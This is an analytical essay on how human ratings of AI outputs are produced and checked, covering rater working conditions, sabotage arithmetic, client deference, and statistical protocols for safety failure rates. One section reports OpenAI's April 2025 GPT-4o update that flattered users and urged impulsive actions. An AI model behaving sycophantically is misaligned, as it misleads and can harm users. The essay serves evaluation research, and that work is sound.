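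Amazon's MTurk also doesn't tell workers why they have lost access to work, according to Krista Pawloski, who works on the platform. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, she said this is supposedly because explanations would help scammers, and objected that it punishes good people for what bad people do.

The same report describes how Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, suspended a former worker's account for violating its guidelines. The worker emailed support and received what looked like an automated reply. Three months later, a manager the worker knew got the account reinstated, but most raters wouldn't have such a contact. The worker concluded that an automated system had raised the flag and that nobody had examined it, though this is a guess. Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately, without notice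 and for any reason, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

As a compromise, a platform could tell raters which tasks are in question without revealing the clues, and have someone who knows the clues hear their explanation. It could also watch raters judge a few new outputs. Either option would cost more than a form letter, which may be why platforms with thousands of easily replaced contractors don't seem eager to try them.

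Secrecy may also affect the ratings given by people who haven't been accused of anything. If raters have heard that fast work and polished prose look suspicious, they may wait before submitting or make their writing less polished, neither of which makes a rating more accurate.

### Choosing the worst response on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and claimed to sabotage the training by choosing responses at random or picking the worst one. This is one anonymous account, and nobody has checked it against the ratings. IBTimes Australia gives a fuller version of the quotation, in which the contractor doubts that the sabotage makes much difference because hundreds of other people rate the responses too.

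In a large pool, that is probably right. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A, and 1% of ratings come from saboteurs who record the opposite of what they think. A's share falls only slightly, to

0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 79.4%.

If the same 1% chose at random, A's share would be 79.7%, so deliberate bad choices do twice as much damage as random ones. One saboteur does more damage in a smaller pool. If only ten raters on a project know the language or the medical specialty, one saboteur lowers A's share to 74%. When only one person rates each response, there is no other rating to offset a bad choice.

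A rater who chooses at random and a saboteur who always picks the worst response would both escape the search for AI-written text if they wrote their own explanations. Repeat ratings would expose the random rater, but the saboteur would look perfectly reliable. Gold items should catch both, unless the saboteur can recognise them.

### Quality scores and time limits

Most raters do not cheat or sabotage their work, and they have to meet targets for quality and speed. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, 2025) and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union represents workers in this industry and has an interest in showing that their conditions are bad. Respondents came through social media and worker networks, so the percentages describe only them, not the whole workforce. Some also did other jobs, such as writing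 content.

Only 14% said that the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. These answers add up to 100%, so the survey apparently didn't offer "mostly clear", which some of the 50% might have chosen. The report's summary also claims that 87% regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure includes everyone except the 13% who said this never happens. A smaller share, 46%, said it happens several times a week or more, which is still worrying.

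In one interview, a GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to be 97% accurate, although the written guidance did not cover the range of AI responses they saw. Unclear standards like these might affect ratings, because if accuracy means matching a reference rating of something as subjective as tone, the surest way to reach 97% is to predict what the person who set the reference would say.

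A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer who had none in the subject. There was an appeal procedure, but managers preferred to avoid the work of handling appeals and told the worker to raise their average by completing more good tasks. This is poor advice for the rater, and it is worse for the data because the non-expert's correction stays in the record. If a reviewer has accepted 94 of a rater's 100 tasks, one successful appeal raises the score to 95%. Without the appeal, the rater would need 20 more accepted tasks in a row to reach 95% (114/120).

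Time limits are the other common complaint. In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt it was often too short for accurate work. A worker at Telus, another contractor, said raters were paid for five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, even if they spent ten minutes on it.

Other raters have told journalists much the same. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian report for which ten current and former GlobalLogic staff spoke about rating Google's AI products. One had ten minutes per task. An anonymous contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said her client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for overruns. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50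 interviews, also mentions lower pay for overtime. These reports come from different companies and countries, so the practice is probably widespread, although all rely on workers who agreed to talk.

Bonuses can have the same effect as penalties. Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. A worker would have 7.2 minutes per task if they worked all 24 hours, or 4.8 minutes if they worked 16. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate and said that contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task. Its published reply did not address this bonus.

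Short time limits probably favour responses that merely sound right, because raters notice a polite tone at once but need time to find a false claim late in a long response. Time limits may also affect who rates which responses. More than 60% of the survey's respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If careful raters skip long responses, those responses will tend to go to raters who are willing to skim.

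Raters may also lack the expertise to judge a response. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised responses they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who was unsure about garlic oil could previously have left the response to somebody who knew about botulism, but after the change might approve the clear instructions and ignore the chemistry. The old policy wouldn't have helped the five raters in the earlier example, though, because they didn't realise they were missing anything.

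### Facebook's moderators and their auditors

Content moderators, who judge people's posts rather than AI outputs, had a version of these quality scores before chatbots were common. The Trauma Floor, Casey Newton's 2019 investigation for The Verge, described a site in Phoenix where employees of a contractor, Cognizant, decided whether posts broke Facebook's rules. Auditors re-checked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and Facebook's own staff re-checked some of the auditors' decisions. The results produced an accuracy score with a target of 95%.

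Moderators could lose their jobs over a few errors a week, so they had a strong incentive to dispute an auditor's findings. One moderator complained that the score only measured agreement, so that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious offer of heroin, the decision counted as correct. A former auditor said that moderators had tried to intimidate him into changing his rulings, and that he had started bringing a gun to work.

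The dispute procedure therefore put pressure on both moderators and auditors. A moderator scored higher by guessing the auditor's view than by reading the policy afresh, and an auditor could avoid a confrontation by restoring the lost mark. Both responses would raise the accuracy score without improving decisions about posts. Newton's interviews don't show how often either happened.

Cognizant announced later in 2019 that it would leave this kind of work. Many AI raters now work from home, which should make threats in the car park less likely, but the incentives remain where keeping the work depends on a score. The former Outlier worker's account suggests that some raters now have the opposite problem of managers who discourage disputes altogether.

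### Labels that follow the client

Auditors are also accountable to others. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for AI developers, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. The annotators labelled photographs and video, so the findings apply to ratings of AI outputs only by analogy.

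At the Argentine company, annotators took their questions to a reviewer. Questions the reviewer couldn't answer went to the team leader, then to a quality analyst, and then to the client, whose decision was final. A reviewer called Elisabeth recalled being certain of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong. She may have been, but she seems to have treated the client's disagreement as sufficient proof.

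On another project, a prospective client gave the team footage of a petrol station and let them choose their own vehicle categories. The annotators debated whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need their own category, but the quality analyst said they also tried to guess what the client would value most. Experiments on accountability suggest that people think more carefully when they don't know what their audience wants. But in a business that depends on winning contracts, people who don't know the client's view may just try harder to guess it.

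The team leader suggested that each annotator handle only one category to simplify the counting, and the analyst wondered how anyone could then check the results. The client wouldn't pay for a second count. Nobody could measure agreement between annotators because each vehicle had only one label.

The founder of the company in Sofia said they usually obey the client when in doubt. This is harmless in some cases but a serious problem in others. One client wanted outlines of the damaged areas in photographs of cars. Where a scratch ends and a dent begins is partly a matter of convention, which the client can set. Another client wanted annotators to sort faces by sex, age and seven ethnic categories. A client can't decide how old someone is, and some people's ethnicity isn't visible in a photograph. The annotators nevertheless found the work easy, and the one who managed the project said nobody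 had asked him a question about it.

Miceli and colleagues describe both projects as cases in which people with more power impose meanings on data. They accept that standard labels are not inherently harmful, but they could have distinguished more sharply between facts and conventions that somebody has to choose. On questions of fact, reviewers who all defer to the client add very little evidence, since three approvals may reflect only one opinion.

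The researchers also chose companies with traditional management structures because they expected the hierarchy to be more visible there, so the study can't show how common such deference is. Managers at larger companies confirmed that their companies use similar layers of review. In Sofia, many annotators spoke limited English, and their short answers may make them seem less critical than they were.

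Deference to the client would be a bigger problem in safety ratings, because the client may be the developer of the model being rated. If reviewers have learned that the client's interpretation is usually right, they may resolve doubtful cases in the model's favour without being told to. Miceli and colleagues found that the companies kept no record of who made which decision, and they recommend that datasets state who resolved disagreements. With such a record, an outsider could at least count how many "unsafe" labels changed during review.

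### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI went against some of its own testers when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

To check a new version, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally called "vibe checks". It then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use with those for the existing version. This time the automated evaluations looked good and the users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't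 explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update because a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update because the user data was favourable, and later called this "the wrong call". The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

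Willison (2025), commenting on the post-mortem, concluded that OpenAI had trusted its automated evaluations and user tests over the vibe checks. That is accurate, but the user tests were also human ratings. OpenAI had two groups of raters who disagreed, and it sided with the larger one. Having more raters does not correct for a bias they share, and people tend to prefer answers that flatter them.

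The user data was also a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If training on users' approval had made the model more flattering, a test based largely on users' approval would tend to count that as an improvement. The testers were a more independent check because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and with their own sense of how it should behave.

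Whether the decision was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how often testers had doubts about other updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not report how often testers had doubts about the others. Their unease about this one was a strong warning if they had never complained before, but weak evidence if they thought every new version felt slightly off. People write post-mortems about cases in which the doubters turned out to be right, not about vague doubts that came to nothing.

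Coyne argues that simply disagreeing with testers who supply evidence is not enough to justify overriding them. OpenAI had a reason beyond disagreement, but it was weak because the company had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The testers' doubts were also easy to set aside because they were vague. If each tester had answered a few fixed questions, including whether the model agreed with users too readily, managers would have had to reject a definite finding rather than a feeling.

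OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user data looks good. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions.

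The commitment to block releases addresses the override most directly, but OpenAI did not say who would have the power to block one or how serious a tester's doubt would have to be. OpenAI also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Their feedback could help if they report specific problems, though asking more users whether they like a model could repeat the original mistake. Under the guides that Cox saw in 2026, contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, so OpenAI was still working on the problem more than a year later. Those guides govern how contractors rate a response, but a manager could still release a model the contractors had rated badly.

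## Tests of procedures meant to protect ratings

OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update concerned what managers do with ratings, but other procedures can protect ratings earlier, while people are producing and reviewing them. Each procedure helps against some errors but not others. The evidence for them ranges from simulations with real ratings to argument alone.

### More raters for each output

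Averaging several people's ratings of the same output protects against random error. The raters' slips and quirks partly cancel out, while the differences between outputs remain. With k raters per output, the variance that comes from raters and error shrinks to one k-th of its size, and the reliability of the average follows the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

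where ICC is the figure for a single rater. For chatbot replies, Broukhim and colleagues measured 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. At 0.3, three raters give 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, five give 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68, and ten give 3.0 / 3.7 = 0.81. Reaching 0.9 would take 21 raters, so each gain costs more than the last.

Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability takes three or four raters and good reliability about nine, so a dataset would cost roughly three to nine times as much as one with a single rater. They calculated these numbers from the variances in their data, much as one would with the formula, so the numbers aren't an independent test of it. In a direct test, two separate panels of nine would rate the same replies, and researchers would compare the panels' averages.

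Another suggestion is to use an AI system to decide where extra raters are worth the money. When the AI's scores for two replies were furthest apart, a single rater preferred the same reply as the full panel on 76% to 78% of prompts. When the scores were closest, the figure was only 49% to 52%. Using two raters instead of three where the scores are far apart would cut the cost of rating those prompts by a third. But if the AI system and the raters are both biased towards long answers, the prompts where that bias is strongest would get the fewest ratings.

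Adding raters does not reduce a bias they all share. Suppose the variance of single ratings is 1.0, of which 0.2 comes from real differences in quality, 0.1 from a preference for long answers shared by all raters, and 0.7 from individual raters and error. The ICC is 0.3, because the shared bias counts as a difference between outputs. Averaging ratings from more raters reduces only the 0.7 that comes from individual raters and error.

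| Raters per output | Reliability of the average | Share of its variance that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

With unlimited raters, reliability would approach 1, but the share of variance that reflects quality could not exceed 0.67. A bias that affects every output equally, such as uniform leniency, doesn't appear in these variances.

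### Dividing a budget between outputs and raters

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 outputs rated once each or 50 outputs rated by 20 people each. Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology have used simulations to compare such splits.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical distributions to existing datasets and used them to simulate ratings from a large pool of people and responses from two models. Model A's responses followed the same distribution as the people's, while the researchers slightly altered model B's, so A was better by construction. They checked which combinations of items and ratings per item were enough to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were not enough.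 With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) extended the method to labels. On every dataset they tried, at least one measure gave a reliable comparison with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on the measure. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, accuracy against the majority vote needs many items with a few raters each, because it depends only on the most common answer. Measuring the spread of opinion takes fewer items with many more raters each.

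Accuracy is better measured with more items than with more raters per item. Suppose two models match the majority verdict on 80% and 75% of items, and a single rater departs from that verdict 30% of the time. With 1,000 items rated once, these errors shrink the five-point gap to two points, but the standard error of each model's score is only about 1.5 points. With 50 items rated by 20 people each, the gap stays close to five points, but the standard error grows to nearly six, so the difference between the models is harder to detect.

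One rating per response cannot show how much raters disagree, however many responses the team adds. For example, raters might all agree that half the responses in one dataset are safe and the other half unsafe, but split evenly on every response in a second dataset. With one rater per response, about half the labels in each dataset would be "safe", so the two would look identical. Two raters per response would tell them apart, because the raters would always agree in the first dataset and only half the time in the second. Measuring the split on a single response with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes about 25 raters.

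An earlier study favoured more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. The researchers had only three ratings per item to draw on, so they could not test ten or more. Their result is still what one would expect for an average score. If N outputs each receive K independent ratings,

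variance of the average = V_outputs / N + V_error / (N × K).

With N × K fixed, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when every rating goes to a new output. The same applies to a failure rate, because it is an average of zeros and ones. But one rating per output is a poor design for anyone who needs to know whether a particular output's label is right.

### Raters who judge many outputs

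The Google and Rochester simulations treated each item as if a separate group of people had rated it. In practice one rater judges many items, so a harsh rater affects the ratings of all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by repeatedly drawing random samples from real ratings, sometimes choosing raters afresh for every item and sometimes keeping each rater's judgements together. Model B was a copy of model A with 30% of its responses changed at random.

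The table gives the smallest number of ratings needed to detect the difference, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets. DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and the toxicity dataset contains ratings of social media comments. "Average error" is how far a model's distribution of labels is from that of the human raters.

| Dataset and measure | Raters chosen afresh | Raters kept together |
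|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES, average error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, average error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

The DICES budgets stayed the same, but the evidence became weaker. For accuracy, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When model B differed in only 20% of its responses, accuracy on DICES needed 25,000 ratings if raters were chosen afresh, and even 50,000 were not enough if raters were kept together. An analyst who ignores which rater gave each rating can therefore be much too confident that one model is better.

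The exact budgets are less certain. Pandita and colleagues tested only a few totals, with none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the fivefold increase for toxicity is approximate. Each comment in that dataset also had only about five raters, so a simulated panel of 20 counts the same few people several times. In their results, the advice to use few raters for accuracy held for toxicity but not for DICES, where the best number was 40 per item. This may be because opinion on those conversations is so divided that a single rater reveals little about the majority.

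An operation should store an anonymous rater identifier with every rating and publish it with the data. This takes little effort, but many public datasets leave the identifier out.

### Gold items and pay

Extra ratings reduce the influence of careless raters and saboteurs, while gold items can identify them. Suppose a rater must label at least 15 of 20 gold items correctly. Someone who guesses at random between "safe" and "unsafe" passes 2% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time passes 99% of the time. The test is less fair to raters who are right 80% of the time, because they fail it about one time in five.

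The choice of gold items matters as much as their number. If 16 of the 20 are safe, a rater who labels everything safe passes with 16 correct answers. A safety team should therefore score the safe and unsafe gold items separately.

Tying pay to gold items gives raters a reason to be careful on every item, provided that they can't tell which ones are gold. Let c be what a rater saves by skimming one item, g the share of items that are gold, x the increase in the rater's error rate from skimming, and d the deduction for a wrong answer on a gold item. Careful work pays better when

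g × x × d > c.

If skimming saves 10 cents of effort, 5% of items are gold, and skimming raises the error rate from 10% to 40%, the deduction must exceed 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.30) = $6.67. That is a harsh penalty for one mistake on a task that may pay less than a dollar. Raising the share of gold items to 20% would lower the minimum to $1.67, but a fifth of the rating budget would then go to outputs whose labels are already known.

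This is an argument about incentives, not a test with AI raters. The closest working example comes from university teaching. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes software that students use to grade one another's work under the supervision of teaching assistants (TAs). Students practise on "calibration submissions" with known grades, which instructors can also hide among the real work. The software scores each review by starting from 10 points and subtracting the square of each error, so two errors of one grade leave 8 points and a single error of two grades leaves 6. Students who score at least 35 points over their last five reviews may grade without constant supervision.

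Zarkoob and colleagues advise against relying on a cheaper incentive, rewarding graders for agreeing with one another, because graders who all give high grades can earn the reward without reading anything. The researchers cite a theoretical analysis which found that adding such a reward increases the number of expert checks needed to keep graders honest. The software leaves this reward off by default.

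The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that pay doesn't enable raters to make judgements beyond their ability. A wrong reference answer is worse, because it penalises raters who are right. Experts therefore need to settle the reference answer for each gold item carefully, which is probably the largest cost.

### Repeated items and separate criteria

The 500 repeated items in Ghafouri and colleagues' example would measure fairly precisely how often raters contradict themselves. If raters made the same choice again on 68% of them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The formula for random flips would then give an error rate between 0.17 and 0.24, a range narrow enough to correct a preference estimate.

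Repeats are much less useful for judging individual raters. With ten repeats per rater, the margin of error is almost 30 points, far too wide to justify dismissing anyone. Repeats seem better suited to finding questions that many raters answer inconsistently, so the team can rewrite them, though this use is untested.

Ratings can also go wrong because one quality influences the score for another, which psychologists call the halo effect. This may explain why the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked irrelevant responses as less factual. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, tested whether asking about one criterion at a time reduces the effect. Crowd workers scored 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality, either in separate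 tasks or together. People wrote all the texts, so the result applies to AI outputs only by analogy.

Scoring all the criteria together, rather than separately, made each worker's scores for a text more alike. The variance of those scores across the criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles. Average scores hardly changed.

Some of the difference may come from changes in workers' strictness from one day to the next rather than from a halo effect. The separate tasks appeared on different days, and a worker whose strictness changes between days will give more varied scores even if the score on one criterion doesn't affect the scores on others. Ito and Kashima could have measured this by having workers score the same criterion on two different days.

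Separate tasks paid $0.02 per criterion, or $0.10 for all five, while the combined task paid $0.05. Ito and Kashima also tried to remove the halo effect afterwards with a statistical model that estimates each worker's general impression of a text. With ten workers, the model roughly doubled the correlation between the estimated general quality of reviews and a benchmark built from separate ratings (from 0.31 to 0.60). For the "overall" score of profiles, it lowered the correlation from 0.58 to 0.38. Because the correction is unpredictable, a safety team would do better to pay for a separate question about safety and have raters score the less important criteria together.

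### Safer review

Storing the first rating unchanged takes almost no effort, and a team doesn't need an experiment to justify it. It preserves the evidence on agreement and error and lets the team undo a bad correction.

Blind re-rating is meant to prevent anchoring. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from experiments in which people or AI judges changed their verdicts after seeing someone else's. It also takes more ratings than it first appears to. In the earlier example, a rater and an independent reviewer who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68 of 100 outputs, and they are both right on 64 of those. On the other 32, each is right half the time, so adopting the second rating leaves accuracy at 80%. If a third person, also blind, settles those 32, accuracy rises to about 90%. This takes 232 ratings instead of 100, and the gain would be smaller if raters shared mistakes.

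A blind reviewer also doesn't see the first rater's reasons, and Schaekermann and colleagues found that hearing such reasons made crowd workers more accurate. The reviewer could record a blind verdict first, then read the reasons and record a second verdict. This combination is untested, but comparing the two verdicts could show how often the reasons helped.

Random checks of both accepted and rejected ratings can find mistakes that nobody contests. If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen "safe" labels and finds no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, because at a 3% error rate a sample of that size would contain no mistakes only 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no mistakes found. These figures assume that the reviewer looks for and notices every mistake, unlike the reviewers at the Board of Veterans'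 Appeals.

Agarwal and colleagues report no trial of their blind re-check of granted appeals, but its precision is easy to calculate. If a second judge re-examines 50 randomly chosen granted appeals and finds that 10 should have been refused, the estimated share of mistaken grants is 20%, give or take 11 points. The sample should also include refused appeals, because otherwise the judge would know that every appeal in it had been granted.

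### Appeals that lead to wider checks

Mechanical TA 2 uses appeals to check peer graders as well as grades. Each submission normally receives the median of its peer grades. If a student appeals with a convincing argument, an instructor or TA regrades the work and evaluates every peer review of it, including reviews that were too generous. Students who graded badly can lose their independent status. A TA then regrades everything they review, and only the TA's grade counts.

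The wider check still covers only work that someone chose to contest. Zarkoob and colleagues point out that appeals discourage low grades but not high ones, and they report seeing this in their own classes. Their remedy is to have TAs also check a random selection of work.

In one course with 117 students, TAs wrote 460 reviews for 1,203 submissions, and students made 75 appeals. About 40% of students had earned independent status by the first assignment and about 80% by the second, and the share then held steady. Zarkoob and colleagues take this as a sign that the system motivated most students to review well. But they had no comparison course, and TAs looked at an independent student's grading only in random checks or after an appeal or complaint, so some poor graders may have kept their status undetected. The paper also doesn't report how many appeals succeeded or what the wider checks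 found.

The idea would need some changes for AI rating, because checking all of an output's ratings adds little when there are only one or two. A successful appeal against an "unsafe" label could instead trigger a check of some randomly chosen "safe" labels from the same rater. A developer who appealed would then risk exposing "safe" labels that its model didn't deserve. This would make appeals less one-sided but might deter some justified ones, and a trial would be needed to find out which effect is larger.

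### Accepted human work as a yardstick

Reviewers of AI work may be stricter or less consistent than the people who apply the same standard in real life. One way to allow for this is to have them also judge work that has already met the standard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this with code in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three software projects whether they would accept 296 AI-written patches (code changes). The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted months or years earlier. The maintainers knew that some patches were human-written but not which ones.

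The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the automated tests gave scores 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers did before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. Without the human patches, METR would have overstated the gap by more than 10 points.

Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers reject 32% of acceptable patches and never accept a bad one. Suppose that they also accept 10% of bad patches. If t is the true share of acceptable patches, then

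0.34 = 0.68t + 0.10(1 − t), so t = 0.24 / 0.58 ≈ 41%.

The accepted human patches can't reveal how often maintainers approve bad work. METR would have needed some patches with known faults as well.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% range runs from about 55% to 81%, so a model with an uncorrected score of 34% could have a corrected score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR acknowledges that its published margins leave out this uncertainty. It also notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. If so, they probably accepted more of them than they otherwise would have, which would make the corrected AI scores too low.

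The review was also one-sided, because maintainers could lower a model's raw score but never raise it. In the main analysis, they judged only AI patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted all the others as failures. METR defends this with a check of 31 failed patches, which found that the tests had wrongly rejected an acceptable patch for only 1 of 27 problems. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, which would have made the check better evidence, and OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

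The method takes little extra work, since the 47 added reviews increased the maintainers' workload by about 16%. A safety team could do the same by giving its reviewers some responses that experts had already agreed were safe and some they had agreed were unsafe.

### A protocol for 1,000 safety ratings

An operation can allow appeals and still calculate an unbiased failure rate, meaning one that would be correct on average over many random samples. To do this, it needs an independent panel to judge every response in a group or a random sample of them. The following proposed protocol has not been tested as a whole, although its sampling arithmetic is standard.

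1. The evaluator, not the developer, draws 1,000 responses at random from the kind of use that the rate should describe. One rater labels each response. Gold items go in among them but don't count towards the rate.
2. The evaluator stores every label unchanged, along with the rater's identifier.
3. The developer may contest any label before a deadline. Users and staff may also contest labels, including "safe" ones.
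4. After the deadline, the evaluator gives the panel every response labelled "unsafe", every contested "safe" one and a random third of the remaining "safe" ones. The panel sees them in random order, without the labels or complaints.
5. The panel's blind verdicts alone determine the failure rate. The panel then reads the complaints and may correct individual labels, but these corrections don't change the rate.

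Suppose 60 of the 1,000 responses are truly unsafe. The raters label 100 responses "unsafe", of which 45 deserve it, and miss the other 15. The developer contests 60 of the 100 labels, and nobody contests a "safe" one. If the panel makes no mistakes and the random third is typical, the result is:

| First label | Responses | Panel judges | Unsafe responses found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
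| "Unsafe", contested | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| "Unsafe", not contested | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| "Safe" | 900 | 300 | 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 60 |

The estimated failure rate is 60 / 1,000 = 6.0%, which is correct. The raters' labels alone gave 10.0%. With ordinary appeals, the developer would have had 50 labels overturned and could have reported 5.0%, or 4.5% if it had also contested the other five undeserved labels. Under the protocol, it can't change the rate by contesting more labels, because the panel judges every "unsafe" label.

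A real sample of 300 responses labelled "safe" might include two or nine unsafe ones instead of five, so the rate for these 1,000 responses has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The margin is about 1.8 points if the rate is used as an estimate for all the model's responses. Checking one "safe" label in five instead of one in three would require 120 fewer panel judgements but widen the margin for these 1,000 responses to 1.5 points.

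The protocol also accounts for raters who avoid the "unsafe" label because they expect appeals. Suppose they apply it to only 60 responses, are right about 30 of those, and miss 30 other unsafe responses. The random third of the "safe" labels would then contain about 10 of the missed responses, and the estimate would still average 6.0%, with a margin of about 1.5 points.

Step 5 separates the blind verdict from the complaint because a developer may supply context that the raters didn't have. If the panel used that context only for contested responses, it would judge them by a different standard from the rest. Where context is essential, the evaluator should provide the same kind of context for every response the panel sees.

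The panel will make some mistakes of its own, which responses with known answers can help to correct. Suppose it recognises 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly condemns 2% of safe ones. It would then report a rate of 0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 7.3%, and the evaluator could recover the true rate by calculating

(0.0728 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 6.0%.

This correction needs a good estimate of the 2%. With only 50 known safe responses, the panel would condemn none of them about 36% of the time. The evaluator would then assume that the panel never condemns a safe response and calculate a rate of 0.0728 / 0.90 = 8.1%. With 400, the standard error of the 2% estimate falls to 0.7 percentage points, which still leaves noticeable uncertainty in a rate of 6%. The evaluator should therefore publish both the panel's figure and the corrected one. Neither figure will include a danger that nobody on the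 panel recognises and the known responses don't cover, so a panel judging food storage advice needs someone who knows about botulism.
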